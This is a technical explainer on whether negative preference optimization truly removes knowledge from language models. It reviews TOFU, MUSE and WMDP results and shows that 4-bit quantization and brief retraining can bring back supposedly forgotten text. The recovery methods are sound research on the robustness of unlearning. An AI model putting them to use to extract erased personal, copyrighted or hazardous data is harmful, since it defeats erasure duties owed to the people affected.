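# Does negative preference optimization remove knowledge from a language model or only suppress it?

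## What is NPO, and what would count as removing knowledge?

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a training method for making a language model stop giving chosen answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) as a form of machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Language models memorize parts of the text they learn from, which can include personal details, copyrighted books and information useful for building weapons. European data protection law gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data. A developer could comply by training a new model without that data, but repeating this for every request would cost far too much, so unlearning serves as a cheaper substitute.

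The forget set holds the examples that the model is supposed to forget, and the retain set holds the examples on which it should keep its performance. The original model is the model before unlearning, which has learned the forget set. The retrained model is trained from the start without the forget set and is the standard for perfect forgetting. Retraining is practical on a small benchmark, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with the retrained one.

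### From gradient ascent to NPO

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next word of the training text more probable. Gradient ascent (GA), the older unlearning method, does the reverse on the forget set, making each next word less probable. This is meant to undo the original training, but in practice it tends to wreck the model. The loss that GA raises has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues showed on a simple classifier that GA's updates don't shrink even for an example the classifier no longer gets right, so the weights keep changing long after the answer is gone. In their language-model experiments, general performance quickly fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. After two rounds of GA with an added protective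 term, a model was asked about an author's plans, and its answer began as a plausible sentence but ended in "running running running".

NPO limits this. It derives from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answers and used the forget-set answers as the rejected ones. Their loss compares the current probability of each answer with the probability that the original model gave it, and training pushes the current probability down less strongly as it falls further below the original.

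The NPO loss covers only the forget set, so it does not protect the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore usually add a retain term. Two common ones are ordinary training on the retain set (GDR) and a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on that set (KLR).

The retain term also helped with forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the unlearned model resembled the retrained model more closely on the forget set, but raising it from 2 to 5 reduced the resemblance. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO makes the model forget the particular facts, so the model answers fluently and in the right form but gives the wrong name. A model that never learned the fact would answer this way, but so would a model that still stores the fact and has learned to say something else.

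### The test beds and their scores

Most of the evidence on NPO comes from three benchmarks. Maini and colleagues built TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) from 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, so these people cannot have been in any model's earlier training data. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, which means briefly training it further on this small dataset, and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

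The simplest TOFU score, answer probability, is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A second score, ROUGE, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. A wrong answer in the right form can score well above zero on ROUGE because it shares many words with the correct one. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on questions about the invented authors before it was fine-tuned on information about them, and 0.98 afterward.

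The score that NPO's inventors relied on most is forget quality, and it takes a little more explaining. For each question $q$ in the forget set, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ built on the same template. They then compute the truth ratio,

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

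where $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A low ratio means that the model favours the truth over the alternatives. Doing this for every question gives one set of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. A standard statistical procedure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, then measures the largest gap between the two distributions and turns it into a p-value. That p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 means that the test cannot tell the two models apart, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

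Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one particular reference model, so a model can fail the test without knowing the facts. Maini and colleagues tested a plain Llama-2-7B that had never trained on any TOFU author and so could not have known the facts. Compared with a model retrained on 90% of the data, it scored 0.0031, well below the 0.05 threshold. The score can also improve greatly while a model still recites the answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used GA to unlearn 1% of TOFU, and forget quality rose from about $10^{-21}$ to about $10^{-5}$. That is a large improvement, though still below the threshold, yet the model was still reciting forget-set answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the formula with the original wording, the score dropped to about $10^{-31}$.

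The second benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Models that had not been trained on these texts before were fine-tuned on them. Two of the benchmark's scores, VerbMem and KnowMem, matter here, and both run from 0 to 100. VerbMem measures how much the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set overlaps with the true one, given the passage's opening. KnowMem measures how much the model's answers to questions about the content overlap with the correct answers. *MUSE* also computes KnowMem on the retain set to check what the unlearning has damaged.

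| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: KnowMem on retain set | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: KnowMem on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

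The retrained models do not score zero, partly because some overlap comes from guessing and common phrasing. On Books there is probably a further reason, since the retain set consists of articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and a model trained on those can answer some questions about the novels. Zero is therefore the wrong target. NPO alone reached it on both corpora, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so the model had stopped working. An unnaturally low score can also be a privacy risk. Lee and colleagues found that when unlearning makes a text abnormally improbable, an outsider can infer that the text was once in the training data.

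The News row for NPO with GDR shows why one score is not enough. That model had almost entirely stopped reciting the articles but answered questions about them nearly as well as the original model. On Books, NPO with KLR came close to the retrained model on both forget-set scores, but its performance on the retain set fell considerably.

The third benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), uses four-option multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The score is accuracy, and random guessing gives 25%. The model learned this knowledge during its original large-scale training, not in a short round of fine-tuning beforehand. That is closer to the real problem, but it leaves researchers without a retrained model to compare against, because nobody is going to repeat the original training just for that. All three benchmarks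 remain in use, and *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests NPO and competing methods on each of them.

### Two standards of success

The usual standard for unlearning is behavioural and requires the unlearned model to respond as the retrained model would. Forget quality and the comparison with MUSE's retrained models both measure this. A stricter standard concerns what is still in the weights, and requires that the fact be no easier to recover from the unlearned model than to teach to a model that never knew it. A method that meets this stricter standard has removed the fact. If the model no longer gives the fact under normal questioning but someone can still recover it, the method has only suppressed it.

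A model can meet the first standard and fail the second. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, has books that include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Suppose that a model that has gone through NPO is asked for two of his books and outputs two plausible titles that do not exist. The retrained model does the same, and the statistical test shows no difference between the two models across the whole forget set, so the NPO model meets the first standard. Both models are then fine-tuned briefly on text that never mentions *Le Petit Sultan*, and asked again. The retrained model outputs another made-up title, but the NPO model outputs "Le Petit Sultan". The NPO model fails the second standard because the title was still in its weights.

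The example is hypothetical, but the question comes from a real test in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). The test gives the model *Promise by the Seine*, asks for other books by the same man, and counts the attack as a success if *Le Petit Sultan* appears. NPO doesn't always meet even the first standard. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a small model, Phi-1.5B, often still repeated TOFU answers verbatim or nearly so after NPO, and in such cases there is no need to look for hidden knowledge.

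Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a formal definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original model's weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their illustration is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should have come out the same, apart from the randomness in any training run. They limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

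Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so researchers test for the fact by trying to recover it. A successful recovery shows that the fact was still in the model, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), sorts unlearning methods by aim and places NPO under removal, since it changes the weights in order to reverse training. It also concludes that GA and the methods derived from it mostly suppress knowledge in practice, so it does not help much to ask what a method's inventors intended. Ren and colleagues add that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, whereas a legal duty to erase data may call for strong guarantees of removal. The distinction also matters for models whose weights are public, because anyone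 who holds the weights can retrain them.

### The control that every recovery test needs

Researchers have looked for leftover knowledge mainly by rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, retraining the model briefly, reading its internal states, and rephrasing the questions or asking them many times.

Each of these can produce a correct answer from a model that never stored it. TOFU gives Al-Kuwaiti's father as a florist, and any fluent model asked for the father's occupation often enough will eventually say "florist" by chance. It is much less likely to guess *Le Petit Sultan*. Brief retraining may teach the model the fact rather than recover it, since the new training text may contain the fact or hint at it. A sufficiently strong attack can also supply the answer itself. Ren and colleagues describe work on attacks that tune the numerical form of a prompt until the model gives the desired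 answer, and these attacks also produced facts that the model had never seen.

The remedy is to give the retrained model exactly the same treatment as the unlearned model, such as the same rounding of its weights or the same hundred tries at a question. Only the unlearned model's lead over the retrained model then counts as recovery. Deeb and Roger object that earlier relearning tests lack this comparison. The number of training steps it takes to bring back a fact means little without knowing how many steps a model without the fact would need to learn it.

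They ran a control of this kind using randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never trained on any of the birthdays was retrained in the same way on some of them, then answered multiple-choice questions about the others. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so a much higher score from an unlearned model could hardly come from the retraining alone. For WMDP, there is no model trained without the relevant data to use as a control, so the guessing rate has to serve as a rougher baseline, which makes a small recovery harder to interpret.

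## What does the NPO loss ask the model to change?

The NPO loss depends on only one thing about the model, which is how probable it makes the forget-set answers. Let $x$ be a question from the forget set and $y$ its answer. The original model gives this answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives it $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. Write $r$ for the second probability divided by the first. For each pair, the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed is

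$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

and training minimizes its average over the forget set. The developer chooses the positive constant $\beta$, which controls how soon the training eases off.

### How the push fades

Training starts from the original model, so the ratio $r$ is initially 1 and the loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$. As the answer becomes less probable, $r$ falls toward 0 and the loss falls toward $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 1 = 0$. The loss can't go below 0 because $r$ can't be negative. GA minimizes $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which has no lower bound. Each halving of the probability lowers it by another 0.69, however improbable the answer already is.

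The gradient, which determines how each example changes the weights, follows the same pattern. Differentiating the loss gives

$$W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x), \qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

The term after $W$ is the GA gradient, so for any single example NPO pushes in the same direction as GA, and $W$ sets the strength. At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so the first step is a GA step. As the answer becomes less probable than it was originally, $W$ shrinks toward 0. If $\beta$ is very close to 0, $r^{\beta}$ is close to 1 whatever the probabilities are, so $W$ stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as GA.

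Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked $W$ while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU. The average $W$ fell rapidly from 1 to about 0 during a run of about 60 steps. They also found that NPO unlearns less strongly than GA and does less harm elsewhere. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model completes exactly when given the rest. On the forget set, with a retain term added to both methods, it fell from 0.77 to 0.08 under NPO and to 0 under GA. On the retain set, it fell from 0.83 to 0.17 under NPO and to 0.03 under GA.

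Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about the slowdown, in a setting much simpler than a language model. They used logistic regression, a classifier that chooses between two labels by adding up weighted features of the input. They assumed that the forget set has no more examples than the input has features, and that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another as vectors, so that unlearning one barely affects the rest. Under GA, the distance from the starting weights then grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. Under NPO it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $t$. (The distance counts only movement that changes the classifier's scores on the forget set.)

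Once an answer's log-probability has fallen by $d$, $W$ is roughly $2e^{-\beta d}$, so each step lowers it less than the one before. The total fall after $t$ steps is about $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+ct)$ for some constant $c$. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many steps lower the log-probability by only about 23 more. This helps explain why NPO damages a model more slowly than GA does, but we can't infer from it which facts the weights still hold.

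### A worked example

Take an answer of 50 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for the preference-training methods they compared with NPO. The probability of the whole answer is the product of 50 token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of 50 terms. Suppose that training has lowered this sum by 50. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is $e^{-50}$, and

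$$W=\frac{2e^{-0.1\times 50}}{1+e^{-0.1\times 50}}=\frac{2e^{-5}}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.013.$$

The push on this answer is down to about 1.3% of its initial strength, and the loss has dropped from 13.9 to 0.13. But a fall of 50 spread over 50 tokens is a fall of 1 per token, which makes the average token only about 2.7 ($e$) times less likely. If the original model gave each token a probability of 98%, the new model gives it about 36%, provided that the preceding words are correct. The token could easily still be the most likely one. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ in their benchmark. With that setting, $W$ reaches 0.013 when the sum has fallen by only 10, which makes the average token about 1.2 times less likely.

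The fall may also be very uneven. If all of it came from one token, say part of a book title, that token would be about $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely and the other 49 would be unchanged. The loss and $W$ would be the same. As Wang and colleagues point out, NPO sets one weight for the whole answer, so when $W$ shrinks, it shrinks for every token, including any that carry the fact and whose probabilities have hardly changed.

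When $W$ is small, therefore, the loss has almost stopped pushing down the probability of this answer. We can't tell from $W$ alone whether the model still holds the fact, because earlier weight changes may or may not have destroyed it. Training can also go further than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its updates to the size of recent gradients, so when $W$ shrinks for all answers together, the updates need not shrink as much. Experiments are needed to determine whether facts can come back because the loss pushes less as $W$ shrinks.

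Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to NPO's comparison with the original model. They found that $W$ is close to 1 for nearly all examples during the first pass through the data, so NPO starts out much like GA and does much of its damage then. They also found that NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of TOFU's answers but only 0.58 on the shorter half. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides the answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$. Its loss, in the usual form, is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$. On the 5% task, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO. SimNPO's loss still depends only on the probabilities of the forget-set answers.

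### Many sets of weights satisfy the same loss

Forgetting 20 TOFU authors means forgetting 400 question-answer pairs, so the NPO loss depends on 400 probabilities. Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion weights, and many different settings of those weights produce the same 400 probabilities and therefore the same loss.

A model that no longer stores the title *Le Petit Sultan* can therefore have the same loss as one that still stores it but has learned to begin its answer differently. The retain term doesn't distinguish them either, because it covers other authors. Neither term directly measures the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer before producing a word.

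There is some reason to expect the fact to survive. Training starts from weights that contain the fact, and any change that makes the answer improbable lowers the loss. Diverting the answer may take a smaller change than erasing the fact. But this argument only shows what the loss permits. NPO alters weights that help produce the answer, so it could still destroy the fact.

There is experimental evidence that the loss does not even determine how the model behaves. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and used several gradient-based methods to make them forget one digit. They matched each method's loss on the forgotten digit to that of a retrained network. The resulting networks still differed from one another and from the retrained network in their outputs and in how often they recognized the digit.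 The experiment did not test language models or measure stored knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also used a linear approximation to compare the NPO model with the retrained model. In general, the gap between their outputs closes only if $W$ reaches zero or if the retrained model already predicts the forget-set answers perfectly. NPO's target isn't the retrained model. A model that was never trained on an answer still gives it some probability, because it has learned what such answers usually look like, but the NPO loss keeps falling as the probability drops below that level.

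The loss also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes NPO because it "lacks an explicit positive preference signal". *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that NPO has no defined scope and so could leave unwanted knowledge in place.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so when one answer loses probability, others must gain it. If wrong answers gain it, the model will respond much as if it had forgotten, but if other wordings of the right answer gain it, the model has only become less likely to use one particular wording.

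In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that much of the probability NPO takes from an answer goes to other wordings, which they call the squeezing effect. They used NPO to make a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, forget 10% of TOFU. One question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes her books. The original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The answer-probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06, which makes the average token about 16 times less likely, a much steeper fall than in the worked example. ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By these scores the model had largely forgotten the answer, but it still said that she writes in English.

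English is an easy guess, so this case is weak evidence by itself. A broader comparison by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence because it includes the retrained model. They had the original model generate many answers to the forget-set questions, sorted them by probability, and used another language model to rate how close each one was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable fifth came closest. The NPO model's answers were only slightly less close than that fifth, and considerably closer than the retrained model's.

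They also tracked the probabilities of these groups of answers during training. Under both GA and NPO, the most probable alternatives at first became more likely while the target answer became less likely. GA later made these alternatives less likely too, as it broke the model, but under NPO their probabilities stayed high.

NPO does better on the benchmark scores in the same paper. Li and colleagues combined four measures of memorization, including the probability of a paraphrased answer, into a single score that is higher when the model has memorized less. On the 10% task with Llama 3.1 8B, NPO with a retain term scored 0.57, the same as the retrained model. On the 1% task it scored 0.31 and the retrained model 0.53. The score therefore detected leftover knowledge on the 1% task but not on the 10% task.

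*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, called the probability seesaw, based on the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. When the original model has several plausible candidates, unlearning first lowers the probability of the top one, and the second takes its place, which may reveal the same information. Further training also lowers the probability of the tokens that replaced it, and the probability spreads over random tokens. In a Gemma model that strongly favoured a single token, the probability spread out without the first stage.

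A runner-up can be almost identical to the original answer. In one of their examples, they asked an NPO model for the email address of an invented woman, Isabella Marquez, and it got only one letter wrong, writing "futuromail" instead of "futuramail". The answer's ROUGE score was 0.09, which would normally be taken as successful forgetting.

The two accounts fit together if the squeezing effect is the seesaw's first stage and a run's settings determine how far it gets. Xu and colleagues tested NPO with two retain terms on the 10% TOFU task, counting an answer as forgotten if it left out most of the key details or contradicted the true answer. With GDR, the model had forgotten every answer, but its fluency on these questions was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. With KLR, fluency was 3.76, but the model had forgotten only 68% of the answers. The GDR result is weak evidence of removal, because a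 model that produces near-gibberish can't state a fact even if it still stores it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, presents the shift toward paraphrases as a general property of NPO, which goes beyond the evidence. Probabilities sum to one, so probability taken from one output must go to others, but in the experiments it went to paraphrases in some runs and to random tokens in others.

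### The original results on TOFU

The best evidence for NPO comes from its inventors, Zhang and colleagues, who unlearned parts of TOFU from Llama-2-7B-chat. They made ten passes over the data with each method and averaged the results over five runs. They compared each method at its highest forget quality. This helps GA, whose forget quality rises briefly and then collapses, but NPO still did better.

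When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, some older methods also passed the forget quality threshold of 0.05. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, every older method failed, and only NPO with GDR kept its forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

The same combination was the only one to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50% its forget quality dropped to about 0.001, but it passed again when Zhang and colleagues gave the retain term five times its usual weight. With twelve times the usual weight, it passed at 90%. For tasks above 10%, they computed forget quality on the standard 10% subset, so those results don't cover every forgotten author.

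NPO's results depend heavily on the settings. Fan and colleagues used a similar setup and also got NPO well past the threshold at 5%. Wang and colleagues used a different value of $\beta$ and KLR as the retain term. In their runs on Llama-2-7B, NPO passed the threshold at 1% but fell far short at 5% and 10%.

Even the best of these results concern only the behavioural standard, which the forget quality metric tests only on the original questions. A model that still stores the facts could pass. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to recover the forgotten facts from their models and left harder tests to future work, including adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to draw out what a model would normally not say.

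## Does rounding the weights to 4 bits bring forgotten text back?

Researchers usually train and test unlearned models with 16 bits of storage for each weight, which for a model with 7 billion weights comes to about 14 gigabytes. People who run models on their own machines often save memory through quantization, which means storing the weights at low precision by rounding each of them to one of a few values. With 4 bits there are 16 such values, and the same model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. Quantizing a model involves no further training and requires no access to the forget set. Yet Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can make a model recite text that it had apparently forgotten. (Their first author is Zhiwei Zhang, not the Ruiqi Zhang who led the work on NPO.)

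Quantization is a useful test for leftover knowledge because rounding adds no information about the forget set. If a passage comes back after rounding, it must still have been in the model's weights after unlearning.

### How rounding can undo an update

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups and finds the largest absolute weight in each group. With $N$ bits, the step $\Delta$ and the rounded weight $Q(w)$ are

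$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},\qquad Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. At 4 bits the step is 0.08/8 = 0.01, so every weight in the group is rounded to a multiple of 0.01, and a weight of 0.0312 becomes 0.03. Now suppose NPO has raised this weight by 0.00005, to 0.03125. It still rounds to 0.03, just as it would have without unlearning.

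Updates this small are realistic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00001, and the AdamW optimizer typically moves a weight by about that much in one step. A change of 0.00005 therefore takes about five steps in the same direction. Ordinary training often uses rates at least ten times higher, but unlearning researchers choose low rates to protect the model's other abilities.

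A change to a weight survives rounding only if it carries the weight across a boundary between two rounding intervals, as Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that the change must exceed the step, which is too strict. At 4 bits, where the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.03498 rounds to 0.03, but adding 0.00005 takes it to 0.03503, which rounds to 0.04. If the weights lie evenly across the intervals, the share that cross a boundary is the update divided by the step, which is 0.00005/0.01, or 0.5%, at 4 bits. At 8 bits the step is 0.08/128 = 0.000625, and the share is 8%.

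At 4 bits, 99.5% of the unlearned model's weights in this example round to the same values as the original model's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, and so still has the original's knowledge.

This is probably right in outline, but it can't be the whole explanation. By the same arithmetic, 92% of the weights revert even at 8 bits, yet the unlearning survives at 8 bits in the experiments below. A weight that does cross a boundary moves by a full step, which at 4 bits is 200 times the original update. If 0.5% of the weights move by 0.01, the average change is 0.00005, the same as before rounding. Rounding therefore preserves the average size of the update but replaces many small changes with a few large ones, and which weights change depends on how close each was to a boundary. At 8 bits, 16 times as many weights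 move, each by a sixteenth as much, so the result stays closer to the pattern of changes that training produced. This arithmetic doesn't show how much of that pattern a model needs to keep a text suppressed.

Another possible explanation is that the loss changes steeply near the unlearned weights. Khan and Sohel (2026) argue in *DurableUn* that if unlearning raises the prediction loss on the forget set by $M$ while moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$, the slope of the loss must be at least $M/\rho$ somewhere along the way. A large change in behaviour over a short distance therefore needs a steep slope, where a small disturbance such as rounding can reverse the change. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a similar explanation, and its training method aims for a flatter region of the loss.

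The steepness argument shows that rounding could bring a text back, but rounding can also move the loss in the opposite direction. Khan and Sohel go further and derive a minimum amount of recovery. That step doesn't hold in general, because the inequality they use only sets a maximum on how much the loss can change.

### The original experiment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested GA and NPO on both halves of MUSE, News and Books. They ran each method alone, with GDR, and with KLR, for ten passes over the data on News and five on Books. They then rounded the resulting models to 8 and 4 bits. They also rounded the original and retrained models to 4 bits as controls for the recovery test. Each cell below gives the score at full precision and then at 4 bits.

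| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: KnowMem on retain set | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: KnowMem on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
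| NPO with GDR | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO with KLR | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

On Books, the model trained using NPO with GDR produced continuations of Harry Potter passages that had almost nothing in common with the novels at full precision, with a VerbMem of 0.4. At 4 bits its score was 66.0, compared with 85.3 for the original model and 13.6 for the retrained model, both also rounded to 4 bits. Its lead over the retrained model was about 73% of the original's lead. For NPO with KLR, the figure was 80%.

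On News, rounding raised the score for NPO with KLR from 16.6 to 34.1, nearly matching the rounded original model's 34.2. The rounded retrained model scored 18.5. There was less to recover on News because rounding cut the original model's recitation score from 58.4 to 34.2. The rounded original and rounded retrained models differ by only about 16 points on News, compared with about 72 on Books, so Books is the better test of whether memorized text has come back.

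The model trained with NPO and KLR had also lost much of its ability to answer questions about the retained news articles, and rounding raised that score from 33.3 to 48.8. Its three News scores at 4 bits were 34.1, 53.7 and 48.8, close to the rounded original model's 34.2, 54.4 and 48.2. Rounding thus reversed both the forgetting and the damage to retained knowledge, as one would expect if it undid most of the update.

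A privacy score fits the same explanation. It measures how well an outsider could tell from the model's predictions that the articles had been in its training data. The retrained model scores zero, and a large score in either direction reveals that the articles were used. NPO with GDR scored 107.2 on News at full precision, because unlearning had made the articles abnormally improbable. At 4 bits it scored −99.8, the same as the original model, because the articles had become abnormally probable again.

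Rounding the weights to 8 bits brought back almost none of the forgotten text. VerbMem for NPO with GDR was 0.1 on News and 0.9 on Books. With KLR it was 17.0 and 11.7, close to the scores at full precision.

The forgotten text also returns under 4-bit methods that are more careful than round-to-nearest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two of them on News, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors. NPO with GDR had a VerbMem of 30.1 under GPTQ and 29.4 under AWQ, compared with 33.2 under round-to-nearest. With KLR, the scores were 32.8 and 31.6, compared with 34.1. The sample text is general, often from Wikipedia, so reducing errors on it need not preserve the unlearning.

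### Where the headline figures mislead

In the result that people usually quote, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that GA and NPO models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The 83% is hard to interpret because a model that never saw the text would also score above zero. On News, the retrained model never saw the text, yet after rounding, its VerbMem is 54% of the rounded original model's and its KnowMem is 66%.

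The denominator also seems to change between the two figures. In the paper's example, a GA model on Books keeps 13% of its knowledge before rounding and 89% afterward. The 89% is the GA model's score after rounding, 75.6, divided by the original model's score after rounding, 85.3. Dividing by the original model's score before rounding, 99.8, would give 76%. Comparing rounded models with rounded models is reasonable, but part of the rise from 13% to 89% then comes from the original model scoring lower after rounding.

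Some of the knowledge that seemed to return after rounding had never been lost. As in the original MUSE results, the model trained using NPO with GDR no longer recited the news articles but could still answer questions about them. Its KnowMem score was already 46.1 before rounding, so the rise to 51.4 adds little evidence that forgotten facts came back.

The result for NPO without a retain term is hard to interpret because the model had collapsed before rounding. Rounding partly repaired it, which raised its scores on both the forget set and the retain set. At 4 bits it recited less than the rounded retrained model on both benchmarks, so it shows no recovery if recovery means reciting more than that model. But it may still be too damaged to recite well, so its low scores don't show that the text is gone.

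The paper reports two different pairs of full-precision Books scores for NPO with GDR. The main results give a VerbMem of 0.4 and a KnowMem of 13.4, while a later comparison with a modified training method gives 3.2 and 27.4. The 4-bit scores are identical in both places, so probably at most one of the full-precision pairs describes the model that was rounded. This makes little difference to VerbMem, which rises from a very low level to 66.0 either way. But KnowMem rises by 18.5 points from the first figure and by only 4.5 from the second.

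The return was smaller in another of their experiments, which used RWKU, a benchmark that asks models to forget famous people. Lower scores mean more forgetting. After rounding to 4 bits, NPO's score rose from 46.2 to 48.9 on fill-in-the-blank questions (the original model scored 85.9), from 36.1 to 42.7 on ordinary questions (original 76.4), and from 31.8 to 44.0 on adversarial questions (original 77.7). Rounding therefore closed between 7% and 27% of the gap to the original model. As with WMDP, the knowledge comes from the model's original large-scale training, so there is no retrained model to serve as a control, which makes this rise harder to interpret than the one on Books.

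### Later tests on MUSE

Two later groups found the effect again on Books. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an NPO model had a KnowMem of 2.1 at full precision, 2.1 at 8 bits and 30.3 at 4 bits. Its retain-set scores, 55.3 before rounding and 48.8 at 4 bits, show that it hadn't collapsed. In the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the retrained model scored 24.1 on the same measure at 4 bits, though it had never seen the novels. Most of the NPO model's 28-point rise therefore took it from an unnaturally low score to the level of a model that never saw the books, and only the last few points suggest memory of them.

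The 2026 results are more informative because they include both controls and cover SimNPO. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) uses NPO and SimNPO as baselines for its own method. The forget-set scores below are again given at full precision and then at 4 bits.

| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
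| Original | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 |
| Retrained | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 29.4 | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 3.5 |
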